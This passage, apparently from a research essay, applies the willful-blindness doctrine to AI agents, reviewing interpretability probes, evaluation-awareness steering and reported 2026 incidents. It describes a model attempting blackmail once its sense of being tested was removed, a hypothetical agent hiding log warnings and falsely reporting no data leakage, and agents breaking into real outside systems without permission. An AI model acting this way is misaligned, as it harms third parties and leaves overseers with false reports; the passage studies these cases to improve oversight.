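None of these deception probes detects willful blindness directly. An agent that never opens the supplier's file can truthfully say that it has not seen the confirmed account number. The probes would have nothing to flag unless the agent also said something it believed to be false, such as that it had no reason to suspect fraud. An investigator could ask the agent whether it had reason to suspect fraud and compare the probe scores for "Yes" and "No", as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. This would be evidence that the agent suspected fraud, but not that it avoided finding out.

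### Putting activations into words

A probe can detect only the property that its training examples label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training them on about a million examples. An investigator could ask an oracle, "What does the model think about this invoice?" without deciding in advance what to look for.

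Activation oracles' answers are hard to rely on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to describe particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention fraud is therefore weak evidence that the agent suspected nothing.

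Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid training a second model to produce descriptions. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Working at Anthropic on its Claude models, they measured how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's final layer, and averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. For an activation *h*, the lens computes

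softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words serve as a description of the activation.

In one example, a user mentioned taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and said the pain was gone. Before the model began its reply, the lens's top words included "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. In another example, a model received fabricated search results and ignored them without comment. The lens ranked "fake", "injection" and "fraud" highly while the model was reading the results, so the model seems to have recognized the trick. An investigator would want this kind of evidence about an agent whose trace never mentions fraud.

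But "fraud" could also rank highly in an agent that had considered fraud and rejected it. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" became the top word, although the model had no reason to believe anything about oranges. The lens detects which concepts a model is representing, so investigators would still need to apply the coherence and use tests to tell a suspicion from a passing thought. The lens mostly identifies concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in one word or word fragment. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that well-practiced misconduct might bypass the representations the lens reads.

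### Altering a model's sense of being tested

Experiments on evaluation awareness come closest to showing that an unspoken belief affects an agent's conduct. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the blackmail scenario described earlier, in which the man having the affair plans to shut the model down. Before the model responded, the lens ranked words such as "fake" and "fictional" highly. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the model's activations without changing the scenario's text.

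Removing the model's recognition that the situation was artificial changed what it did, even though the evidence for this stayed in the prompt. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Most of the altered runs still ended without blackmail, often because the model judged it wrong, so the sense of being tested was only one reason for its good behavior.

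Heidari and colleagues found a looser connection between models' internal representations and their outputs. Their probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, but the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested, and usually did no better than a random direction. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of four of the models could still make them mention being tested more often.

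Altering a direction in a model's internal representations can change the model's behavior even if the direction's natural variation predicts almost nothing about that behavior. Anyone testing whether the model uses the direction should check both the effect of altering it and whether its natural variation predicts behavior. If artificially raising the payment agent's suspicion makes it hold payments, the investigator should also confirm that unaltered copies hold payments more often when their suspicion readings are higher.

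### High probability and true-or-false probes

*Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability, but most probes are trained on examples labeled true or false. A probe output of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that the activations belong with the probe's "true" examples, not that the agent's credence is 0.9. If the payment agent thought fraud only 60% likely but represented that suspicion very distinctly, the probe might still output 0.99.

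The objection is right about those probes, but researchers can train a probe on degrees of belief. They could use bets to estimate the agent's credence for several hundred invoices, train a probe to predict those estimates, and test it on new invoices. If its predictions were nearly always within 0.1 of the credence implied by the bets, a reading of 0.85 would be good evidence of a credence of at least 0.75. At least for the capable models whose statements Smolin and Wilder found informative, researchers could instead train the probe on stated probabilities, which would be easier to collect than bets. But that probe might learn only to predict what the agent will say.

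Models represent some graded quantities. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports probes on 22 models that identified whether the evidence for a medical claim was high, moderate, low or very low in quality. When asked for the grade directly, the models were right about 25 percentage points less often than the probes. This shows that a model can represent finer distinctions than true and false, including some it fails to state. But the grade describes the research behind a claim rather than the model's confidence in it, so the result doesn't show that a probe can read credences.

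*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to estimate how probable a model considers a statement, both alone and assuming something else is true. The probability alone only partly explained how stable the belief was. One agent might put the probability of fraud at 0.8 but lower it to 0.2 assuming the supplier recently moved banks, while another might stay near 0.8. The Court's test doesn't require stability, but if the suspicion is stable, a reading taken twenty steps before the payment is better evidence of what the agent believed when it paid.

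### Looking for a purpose

The avoidance prong concerns the agent's purpose rather than a fact, and researchers have fewer examples to train on. They can collect forged and genuine invoices, but they have no set of agent runs in which they know the agent stayed ignorant on purpose.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) offers perhaps the closest evidence that a model can represent a purpose. The researchers gave a coding model a list of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and looked for a representation of the task it would do next. They found it in 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A description generated from these heads matched the upcoming task at least 90% of the time by the indentation at the start of the new line, a few tokens before the model began the task.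 When the researchers transplanted the representation into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there in different code.

The evidence that the model depends on these 122 heads is more mixed. Performance stayed largely intact when the researchers hid the task description from most other heads in the upper layers. But hiding it from the 122 heads alone also had little effect, and performance fell sharply only when they expanded the set to 250.

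Sen Sharma and colleagues count something as a goal if it forms before the action, can lead to different actions in different settings, and lasts until the action is complete. A purpose of staying ignorant should have the same features. It should be present before the agent skips the file, lead the agent to cut off the payment history instead if the warning would appear there, and last until the agent has paid.

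The coding model seems to keep its goal by repeatedly rereading the list of tasks. The payment agent's instructions don't tell it to stay ignorant, so if it works the same way, it would have to reconstruct that aim at each step from other things, such as the instruction to finish and the signs of fraud. An investigator might then find representations of the suspicion and the goal of finishing, but no separate representation of avoidance.

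Suppressing a thought differs from willful blindness because a model told to suppress a concept has already read it, whereas an agent that avoids the supplier's file is trying not to learn something it has yet to read. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told not to mention a concept stopped naming it, but their text still drifted slightly toward its meaning. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, and a word beginning with "fail" appeared there in 93% of trials.

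The lens has also ranked words such as "secretly" and "hiding" highly in models that were deceiving users or withholding information, but hiding a fact from someone else is also a different purpose from staying ignorant of it. No published study appears to have identified a representation of the purpose of staying ignorant. Researchers could look for one by training one model to leave files unopened when it expects bad news and another to open as few files as possible, then comparing the two models' internal representations. They would still have to show that the same representation occurs in agents without that training.

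### Raising suspicion while the evidence stays the same

An experiment could link the two prongs without finding a representation of avoidance. Researchers would increase the agent's internal suspicion, keep everything it has read the same, and test whether it becomes less likely to look. The blackmail experiment altered a different belief in much the same way, but nobody seems to have tested how changing an agent's suspicion affects its choice to look.

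The payment agent could face the earlier choice between opening and skipping a file that contains a purchase order number. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Compare activations on suspicious and ordinary invoices to find a direction *v* for suspicion of fraud, and check it against the four requirements for belief.
2. Choose a mildly suspicious invoice and stop the agent just before it decides whether to open the file.
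3. In some copies, replace the activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change.
4. Offer bets to a separate group of altered copies, to confirm that their credence in fraud has risen.
5. Let the remaining copies continue, telling half that finding fraud completes the task and half that it means failure.

The values can be the same as before: 3 for the purchase order number, 2 for catching fraud and −10 for failing the task. If finding fraud means failing the task, an agent with credence *p* that the file shows fraud opens it when 3 + 2*p* > 10*p*, or *p* < 0.375. Raising its credence from 0.2 to 0.8 should therefore make an avoiding agent leave the file shut. If finding fraud completes the task, the same change should not deter it from opening the file.

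| Effect on opening when finding fraud completes the task | Effect when finding fraud means failure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Suspicion makes the agent check. |
| None | None | The agent does not use this representation to decide whether to look. |
| None, or rises | Falls | The agent avoids bad news. |
| Falls | Falls | The agent has a reflex against looking, or the change damaged the model. |

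Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, is a crude intervention. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that steering methods balanced intended effects against side effects no better than changing the prompt did. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), prompts influenced a model's sense of being tested more than steering did. But this experiment can't use a prompt instead, because telling the payment agent that fraud is likely would give it new evidence, and the evidence has to stay fixed.

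Steering may also alter something other than suspicion. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a model toward sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it toward scheming. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with random directions and with directions for general caution or confusion. If those lower the opening rate just as much, the result provides little evidence about suspicion.

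Suspicion induced by steering might also respond to evidence differently from ordinary suspicion. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes models that reached the same answer by different routes but then reacted differently to the same new observations. To test for this, researchers could show steered and naturally suspicious copies a note confirming the change of bank and check whether their credences fall by similar amounts. A model might also notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that researchers could train models to detect steering, though detecting it did not help them resist it.

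Researchers could run the experiment in reverse on the original invoice, where the agent did not open the file, by restoring copies of the agent to the moment before that choice and weakening their suspicion. If those copies opened the file much more often, and weakening unrelated directions had no such effect, suspicion was probably part of the reason the agent did not open it.

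## Judging a single agent run on both parts

An investigator judging a single run has to combine strong and weak evidence to decide whether the agent met both parts of the test. The case below, including all its numbers, is invented to show how this might work.

### A report on leaked test data

A company has trained a model to sort customer complaints and asks a coding agent to report whether the model's test scores are valid. The critical fact is leakage, meaning that the training data included examples from the test. If there was leakage, the scores are not valid, because the model could have memorized the answers.

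The agent's log shows five relevant steps:

1. At step 4, it sees that the model scored 98%, while earlier versions scored about 80%.
2. At step 9, it sees that the training file has 2,000 more rows than the documentation says. The test has exactly 2,000 rows. The agent writes, "If those are the test rows, the scores are worthless."
3. At step 12, it opens the first of three training logs. The first line warns of duplicate rows and says that details follow.
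4. At step 13, it reopens that log with a filter that removes every warning, which cuts 40 of 6,000 lines. It then runs the same command on the other two logs.
5. At step 20, it reports, "I found no leakage."

All 2,000 test rows were in the training data. A script in the same folder would have compared the test and training files in ten seconds. The agent had seen the script's name in a folder listing but never ran it.

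The probability of leakage given this evidence depends on whether the three signs are independent. Suppose leakage affects one project in five, and each sign is four times as likely with leakage as without it. If the signs are independent, the odds of leakage rise from 1:4 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. But the extra rows may have triggered the duplicate warning. If so, the warning adds no evidence beyond the row count, and the probability is 80%.

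The belief prong depends on the agent's own credence, which could be 94% if it wrongly treated the warning as a separate sign.

### Five explanations for the filter

The agent may have filtered the log so that it had less to read. It may have forgotten the earlier signs by then. It may have misread the warnings as being about harmless repeats within the training data. It may have been following an instruction to remove warnings. Or it may have expected the warnings to confirm leakage and filtered the log to avoid finding out. Two of these explanations could be true at once, but assuming that exactly one is true simplifies the arithmetic.

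The investigator first estimates how often each explanation is right when an agent filters a log, skips an available check and reports no leakage. Three further facts then help to separate the explanations:

- The filter removed only warnings. An agent trying to save effort would more likely have cut some of the 5,960 routine lines.
- Neither the agent's instructions nor any file it opened mentioned removing warnings.
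- The agent read two unrelated logs in the same run and left their warnings in.

The table gives the starting probability of each explanation and how likely each fact would be if that explanation were right.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Filter removes only warnings | No instruction found | Other logs left unfiltered | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | 40% | 5% | 90% | 30% | 12% |
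| Forgetting | 15% | 5% | 90% | 50% | 7% |
| Misreading | 20% | 10% | 90% | 40% | 16% |
| Following an instruction | 15% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Avoidance | 10% | 40% | 90% | 80% | 64% |

The investigator calculates the final column by multiplying the figures in each row and dividing the product by the sum of all five products. For avoidance, the product is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.0288, and the sum is about 0.0452.

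The first fact alone raises the probability of avoidance from 10% to 25%, but an instruction is then the most likely explanation, at 46%. The search for instructions nearly eliminates that explanation and raises the probability of avoidance to 44%. The unfiltered logs raise it to 64%.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If avoidance starts at 2% instead of 10%, and the other 8 percentage points go to saving effort, the final probability of avoidance is 25%. There is no published figure for how often agents avoid information on purpose, so a real investigator would have to defend their starting probability or report results for several.

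### Evidence that counts only once

The agent filtered three training logs, but the table counts the filter only once because the agent chose the command once and then reused it. An investigator who multiplied in the same figures for the second and third logs would wrongly conclude that avoidance was 96% likely.

The correct rule for two pieces of evidence, *A* and *B*, under an explanation *H* is

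P(*A* and *B* | *H*) = P(*A* | *H*) × P(*B* | *A*, *H*).

The last term is the probability of *B* when *A* has already happened. An agent that has filtered one log will almost certainly filter the next two the same way, whatever its reason. The term is close to 1 for every explanation, so the probability of avoidance stays at 64%.

For the same reason, the final report is weak evidence of why the agent filtered the logs. Once the warnings are gone, an agent would probably write "I found no leakage" under any of the five explanations. The false report is still what makes the agent's conduct harmful.

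The two prongs also depend on each other, because an agent that avoids bad news must at least suspect it. Suppose the chance that the agent thought leakage highly probable when it applied the filter is 90% if it was avoiding the fact, 70% if it was saving effort or following an instruction, 20% if it had forgotten the signs and 10% if it had misread them. The chance that it met both prongs is then 64%, the probability of avoidance, times 90%, or about 57%. Weighting all four figures by the final probabilities gives a 69% chance that the agent met the belief prong, and multiplying 69% by 64% as if the prongs were independent gives only 44%. This makes the case against the agent look too weak, whereas treating related evidence as independent made it look too strong when the investigator counted the filter three times.

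### The civil and criminal standards

American civil cases usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which courts generally decline to express as a number. If we assume that standard means 95%, a 57% chance that the agent met both parts of the test narrowly satisfies the civil standard but falls far short of the criminal one.

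Jurors usually consider each element of a claim separately, and this agent would pass that way too, at 69% and 64%. But the two methods can give different results. If two elements were independent and each 60% likely, each would pass on its own, but the chance that both were true would be 36%.

A company grading its agent can choose its own standard of proof. A 57% chance of willful blindness is more than enough reason to run a ten-second script, but it is a weak reason to withdraw the agent from all such work, because a finding of willful blindness would be wrong in 43% of similar cases even if every number in the table were right.

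A counterfactual test could provide much better evidence. The investigator would restart copies of the agent just before step 13, tell them all that the warnings include formatting fixes they need, and give half of them a reliable note that the two files share no rows. Suppose the copies with the note usually keep the warnings and the others usually remove them. If this result is 70% likely under avoidance and 5% likely under each of the other explanations, the probability of avoidance rises to 96%, and this time the evidence justifies the increase.

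The chance that the agent met both parts of the test would still be only about 86%, because it might have avoided the warnings on a mere suspicion, without believing the fact was highly probable. To reach 95%, the investigator would also need better evidence of how probable the agent thought the fact was, for example from bets.

### One changed fact, four other verdicts

Small changes to the case would put the agent in a different mental state. The table changes one fact at a time, on the assumption that the investigator knows what the agent was thinking.

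| Changed fact | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the script before filtering the logs, and it lists 2,000 shared rows. | Knowledge | The agent has learned the fact, so the filter can only hide it from others. |
| The agent cuts every log it reads to the last 50 lines, whatever it expects to find. | Recklessness | It disregards a risk it is aware of, but it does not cut the logs in order to stay ignorant. |
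| The agent assumes that the extra rows are a new batch of complaints and never thinks of leakage. | Negligence | A careful reviewer would have considered leakage. |
| The agent runs the script before filtering the logs, but a hidden fault makes it report no shared rows. | No fault | The agent checked and had good reason to trust the answer. |

The agent counts as reckless only under *Global-Tech*. The *Model Penal Code* has no avoidance requirement, so under it the same agent could count as knowing about the leakage.

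The agent could also have filtered the logs to stay ignorant but written an honest report, listing the three signs and saying it had not compared the files. It would still meet both parts of the test, but the company would know not to rely on the scores.

### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

In most of the 2026 incidents where agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, the critical fact is that the systems were real. The published record does not show that any of the agents believed this was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, though one case comes fairly close.

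Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that the models believed the systems they first encountered were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

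In the closest case, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that one website's defenses smelled "like the REAL internet", but decided at the next step that it was probably in a simulation. It never systematically tested which was true. When researchers restarted it from about that point and asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when they asked why it was going ahead. Around the same stage, up to 88% of its answers to a different question acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, but this falls short of believing that such effects were highly probable. Readings of its activations suggested unspoken doubts in 44 of the 234 steps at which it called the environment simulated, though Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

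The evidence on avoidance is mixed. When researchers added signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This looks more like recklessness, since an agent that will proceed anyway has little reason to stay ignorant. But when researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned that route in every run. Knowing for certain would have ended its plan, so it had a possible motive for not checking. No published experiment tests whether that is why it didn't check.

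Mythos 5 also received plenty of evidence that the systems were real and explained it away. Separate copies that saw each result in isolation judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but in the original trace Mythos 5 clearly treated only about 1% that way. This resembles the motivated reasoning that Howe and Carroll studied, which the Court's test does not clearly cover.

The other incidents fit willful blindness less well. An internal research model at Anthropic spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) investigating whether the internet was real. It reached the wrong conclusion, but an agent that investigates a question at such length is not avoiding it.

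Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, so the critical fact in its case is that it had no permission. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the runs that researchers repeated from key moments, but it seems to have assumed that it did. When researchers asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of only 25% to a real company unrelated to the exercise. When they asked who had granted permission, it always conceded that it had none, which suggests that it had failed to think the matter through.

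The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, seem to have known too much to be willfully blind. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents realized the activity was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. The investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account.

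The record lacks much of the evidence needed to judge Mythos 5. Anthropic asked the model for probabilities but does not report offering it bets, and found that the wording of a question changed the answers. Anthropic places the most trust in the reasoning trace and the answers to later questions, but both depend on the model's own account of itself, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents separately but does not appear to have published its findings.

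An experiment on the internal research model suggests a way to fill part of the gap. Researchers told the model it could end its task without penalty if an environment failure had made the task impossible, and in every run it gave up soon after its original target went offline. Researchers could give copies of Mythos 5 a quick, reliable way to check whether a host is real, and tell only half of them that they can stop without penalty if it is. If that half ran the check much more often, the prospect of having to stop would be a likely reason the original agent never checked.

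## Whether willful blindness should count as knowledge

Courts treat a willfully blind person as if they had known the critical fact, so someone who carries drugs while willfully blind to them is guilty of the same crime as someone who knew about them. Whether courts should do this is a separate question from whether a person or an AI agent meets the two-part test. Some of the usual reasons for treating willful blindness as knowledge don't apply to agents.

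### The equal-culpability argument

The traditional defense of the doctrine is an argument about blame:

1. A person who does wrong knowingly deserves a certain amount of blame.
2. A person who does the same wrong while willfully blind deserves as much.
3. The law may therefore treat the two alike.

Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, gives a precise version of the second premise. Suppose two people commit the same crime and differ only in that the first knows the critical fact, while the second seriously suspects it and deliberately fails to take reasonable steps to find out. The premise is that the second is at least as culpable.

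The willfully blind person and the knowing person being compared have to be otherwise alike because some people who act knowingly deserve little blame. Sarch imagines a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud. If willfully blind people only had to be as blameworthy as she is, the same reasoning would let courts treat a slightly careless accountant as knowing about a client's fraud.

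The majority in *Global-Tech* also mentioned a different justification, which it traced to *Jewell*. On this view, people who know enough to blind themselves to direct proof "in effect have actual knowledge". If that were true, willful blindness would be a kind of knowledge, and the law would not need an argument about blame.

*Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (Husak and Callender, 1994) gives an example that counts against treating willful blindness as knowledge. Smith and Jones each find a gem and correctly believe, on the same evidence, that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to test his. Jones has a ruby that he knows only a diamond would scratch, but he doesn't try the test because he would rather not know. Either both men know that their gems are diamonds or neither does, since refusing to run a test doesn't give Jones any more evidence. Likewise, if two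 payment agents are equally suspicious of an invoice and only one has a file it could open to check, leaving the file unopened doesn't give that agent more knowledge than the other.

Husak and Callender accept that many willfully blind people know the critical fact, because the evidence that made them afraid to look was already enough for knowledge. The dispute is about the others, who believe the fact is highly probable but are not practically certain of it.

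### Justice Kennedy's dissent

Kennedy rejected both defenses. As a Ninth Circuit judge, he had dissented in *Jewell* in 1976. He argued there that when a statute requires knowledge, a court cannot substitute another state of mind just because it seems equally blameworthy. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, he wrote that "judges should not broaden a legislative proscription by analogy".

This is an objection to the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Husak and Callender defend it by comparing murder with attempted murder. A gunman who misses may be as blameworthy as one who kills, but no court may convict him of murder, because the statute requires a death. They argue that a statute requiring knowledge should limit courts in the same way. Charlow (1992), in *Wilful Ignorance and Criminal Culpability*, found that courts routinely read willful ignorance into such statutes, usually without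 trying to show that the legislature intended it.

The objection applies to judges but not to legislatures, which can write willful blindness into a statute. Minnesota's environmental crimes law, which Simons cites, lets prosecutors establish knowledge by showing that a person took affirmative steps to shield themselves from relevant information. A company grading its own agents is also free to count willful blindness as knowledge.

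Kennedy also doubted the second premise. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and wrote that the answer "is not obvious". He thought elected officials should decide such moral questions. Even if the premise held in criminal law, he saw no use for it in patent law, whose purpose is to promote progress rather than to punish people as they deserve. The majority replied that promoting progress doesn't require protecting companies that encourage infringement and take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of the patent. Adler (2013), in *See No Evil*, agrees with Kennedy that the Court was wrong to bring the doctrine into patent law.

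Kennedy also complained that the Court was breaking new ground, apparently for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without hearing from criminal defense lawyers.

Finally, Kennedy thought the Court didn't need the doctrine of willful blindness. The facts that suggest willful blindness often suggest actual knowledge too, and a jury may infer knowledge from an attempt to avoid evidence. He suspected the majority of assuming that knowledge requires certainty, when the law often treats a judgment of probability as knowledge. He thought a jury could perhaps conclude from Pentalpha's conduct that the company knew it was infringing. He would have sent the case back to the appeals court to review the trial record.

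### Whether the blame is equal

Nobody disputes that a willfully blind person is at least reckless. Simons describes willful blindness as "recklessness plus", so the question is whether deliberately avoiding the truth makes someone as blameworthy as a person who knows it, even though they are less certain.

Husak and Callender doubt that any general answer is possible without a theory of how to measure culpability, and nobody had produced an adequate one. They expect some willfully blind people to be as culpable as those who know, some less and some more. One of their reasons for expecting less blame is that, in drug cases, the willfully blind person is almost always a courier, while the people who organize and profit from the smuggling can hardly avoid knowing about it. This reason doesn't generalize to companies, where the willfully blind person can be the most powerful one. Sarch imagines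 a car company's chief executive who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests, turns down an internal investigation and orders his advisers never to raise the subject again.

Simons mentions the argument that willfully blind people deserve as much blame as people who know, because they would most likely have gone ahead even with full knowledge. But some people avoid information because it would change what they do, as some participants in the hidden-payment experiment seem to have done. The argument implies that these participants are less culpable than people who knowingly kept the extra dollar.

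Yaffe (2018) compares how little weight each person gives to other people's interests. Using a simple formal model, he argues that failing to inquire shows exactly as much disregard for others as acting knowingly. The payment agent can illustrate how this might work, though the calculation below is not taken from Yaffe. Let *B* be the value the agent places on making the payment, *D* the harm if the money goes to a thief, *w* the weight the agent gives to that harm, and *p* its credence in fraud. If the agent knows about the fraud, it pays when

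*B* > *wD*.

If it only suspects fraud, paying without looking is worth *B* − *pwD*. Opening the file for free and paying only if the invoice is genuine is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. The agent prefers not to look when

*B* − *pwD* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

which simplifies to *B* > *wD*, the same condition as before. If *B* is 10 and *D* is 100, for example, the agent has to give the harm a weight below 0.1 in either case. An agent that skips a free check therefore cares so little about the harm that it would also pay a known thief, unless something else stopped it.

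The credence *p* does not affect the result, so an agent with a credence of 0.2 that skips a free check shows as much disregard as one with a credence of 0.9. In this model, the argument for equal blame does not support the Court's requirement of a high probability. That changes if looking has a cost *C*, because the agent then prefers not to look when *wD* < *B* + *C*/*p*, and the cost can more easily excuse a failure to look when the suspicion is weaker. If *C* is 2, an agent with a credence of 0.8 might skip the file while giving the harm a weight of up to 0.125, but at a credence of 0.1 the limit is 0.3.

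### The lawyer and other people with good reasons

Suppose a lawyer is defending a man accused of a shooting who plans to testify that he was not the shooter. She thinks there is a 90% chance that he was. She doesn't ask him, because if he admitted it, she could not present his testimony without knowingly helping him lie. She would have asked if she had expected a reassuring answer. Her 90% estimate satisfies the belief prong, and her silence meets the earlier definition of deliberate avoidance, though a court that requires active efforts to avoid the truth might disagree.

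Many people would still hesitate to call a lawyer who doesn't investigate her doubts about a client's testimony as bad as one who arranges perjury. Deborah Hellman, in an article that Simons cites, argues that such a lawyer should not count as willfully blind if professional obligation keeps her from investigating. Hellman says the same of a doctor who doesn't investigate whether a patient is illegally reselling prescribed drugs. Kennedy cited David Luban's article *Contrived Ignorance* for the similar idea that blame may depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind.

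Reasons for staying ignorant can also reduce blame without removing it. Simons describes Sarch's example of a drug manufacturer that suspects its drug could harm a few patients but skips a study because the delay would deprive many others of treatment. Even if this is the wrong decision, it is nearly justified, so the manufacturer is less culpable than one that sells a drug it knows will cause severe harm to some patients.

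Sarch's own solution depends on duty rather than motive. *Criminally Ignorant* defends a restricted version of the second premise, under which a willfully blind person is as culpable as a knowing one only if their ignorance involves a serious enough breach of a duty to inform themselves. His earlier article, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), argues against the restrictions that Husak, Luban and Hellman proposed.

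This version's verdict on the lawyer depends on whether defense lawyers have a duty to question clients about their guilt. If they don't, her not asking doesn't make her more blameworthy. A lawyer who draws up contracts for a business she suspects of fraud seems different, because the fraud is still going on and her work helps it. The distinction is attractive, but it shifts much of the disagreement to what each profession's duties are.

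### What carries over to an AI agent

The first premise concerns what a knowing wrongdoer deserves, and nobody has established that an AI agent can deserve blame. American law doesn't currently impose duties on agents either. Legal punishment therefore has no obvious role here, but a company might accept a practical version of the argument:

1. A company should not trust an agent that knowingly pays thieves.
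2. An agent that avoids finding out whether it is paying thieves is just as dangerous.
3. The company should therefore treat the two alike.

The second premise is plausible if the company counts only the stolen money, but the two agents need different remedies. The company can make an agent that avoids finding out safe by showing it the confirmed account number before it pays, provided it stops once it knows. This would not help with an agent that knowingly pays thieves. If the company graded both agents as "knowing", the grade would not show which remedy each one needs. Both kinds of agent may exist, since Mythos 5 gave up its attack on a host once researchers told it the host was real, whereas some *SEAM* agents noted the danger and went ahead.

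Deterrence also works differently for agents. Fear of a penalty can make a person open a suitcase, but an agent responds to a penalty only if training has adjusted it to do so or if it anticipates the penalty and cares about it. In training, it is probably safest to penalize the agent for not opening the file, rather than for anything it writes about the file.

Sarch also makes an argument about incentives, which doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. If ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to commit crimes while keeping themselves uninformed. The argument applies well to AI agents, because a company creates the same incentive if it rewards its agent in training for completing payments and forbids only those the agent knows to be fraudulent. A better rule would require the agent to check every change of bank details before paying, so that it could not complete the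 payment by staying ignorant.

The incentive also affects the people who design and buy agents. Suppose two payment agents each pay 100 fraudulent invoices a year. The first thinks fraud is 80% likely each time and deliberately doesn't check the file. The developer of the second has trained it never to consider whether an invoice is genuine. If the law attributes an agent's state of mind to the company using it, a company with the first agent could be willfully blind 100 times a year, while a company with the second might never be. The suppliers go unpaid either way, but the test gives companies a reason to buy the less suspicious agent.

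Part of Sarch's theory of corporations could address this. He argues that when employees culpably keep others in a company ignorant, the law can treat the company as having the missing knowledge. He has human employees in mind, but a developer that removes an agent's suspicions to avoid liability does much the same thing. In that case the developer's purpose matters, and a court would not have to decide whether the agent deserves anything.

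### Whether the test is too narrow

The second payment agent also illustrates the more general complaint that the *Global-Tech* test excuses anyone who never forms a suspicion. Most of the *SEAM* agents that left the extra email unopened probably never formed one.

Some people who suspect nothing still seem to be at fault in a way that resembles willful blindness. Sarch describes a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy. Because of that dislike, the host forgets that the salad dressing might contain seafood and serves it without checking. Sarch classifies this as negligence because the host is unaware of the risk, but argues that the law should treat some serious cases of motivated unawareness as recklessness. A payment agent could be similar if training had made it less likely to consider fraud when doing so would interrupt a payment.

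The test may also demand too strong a suspicion. Husak and Callender imagine a stranger who pays two tourists to carry a suitcase each and tells them that one suitcase is empty, but not which one. Each tourist therefore thinks the chance of carrying drugs is at most 50%. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, the chance is at most one in three. Husak and Callender think the tourists in both cases are willfully ignorant if they refuse to look inside in order to avoid blame, and Sarch agrees that a credence of 30% to 40% can be enough. Under *Global-Tech*, the three tourists would almost certainly not count as willfully blind, and a company could protect its agents in the same way by dividing suspicious payments among them.

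Sarch (2017) argues in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that lawyers, accountants and other professionals have incentives to let themselves remain ignorant of their clients' fraud, but that the existing doctrine covers only conscious efforts to stay ignorant. He proposes that repeatedly and recklessly remaining ignorant should sometimes count as knowledge. This principle would suit AI agents, because their logs record every file they didn't open. One unopened file may be an oversight, but an agent that leaves 300 relevant files unopened after noticing signs of fraud is harder to excuse, even if nobody can prove why it skipped any particular one.

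### Whether the test is too broad

The opposite worry is that the test could count an agent as willfully blind for respecting someone's privacy. An assistant told not to read employees' medical records isn't willfully blind under the earlier definition, because it would leave them unread whatever it expected to find.

A variation on the spa booking from *SEAM* is harder. Suppose the assistant has picked up strong hints that Mei Lin is pregnant, and sees an email to her from a midwife. It would open an ordinary email to check the details of a booking, but it leaves this one unread because it expects private medical news. It then books the hot tub. The assistant believes it is highly probable that Mei Lin is pregnant, and it doesn't look because of what it expects the email to contain. It therefore seems to meet both parts of the test, even though it has a good reason not to read the email.

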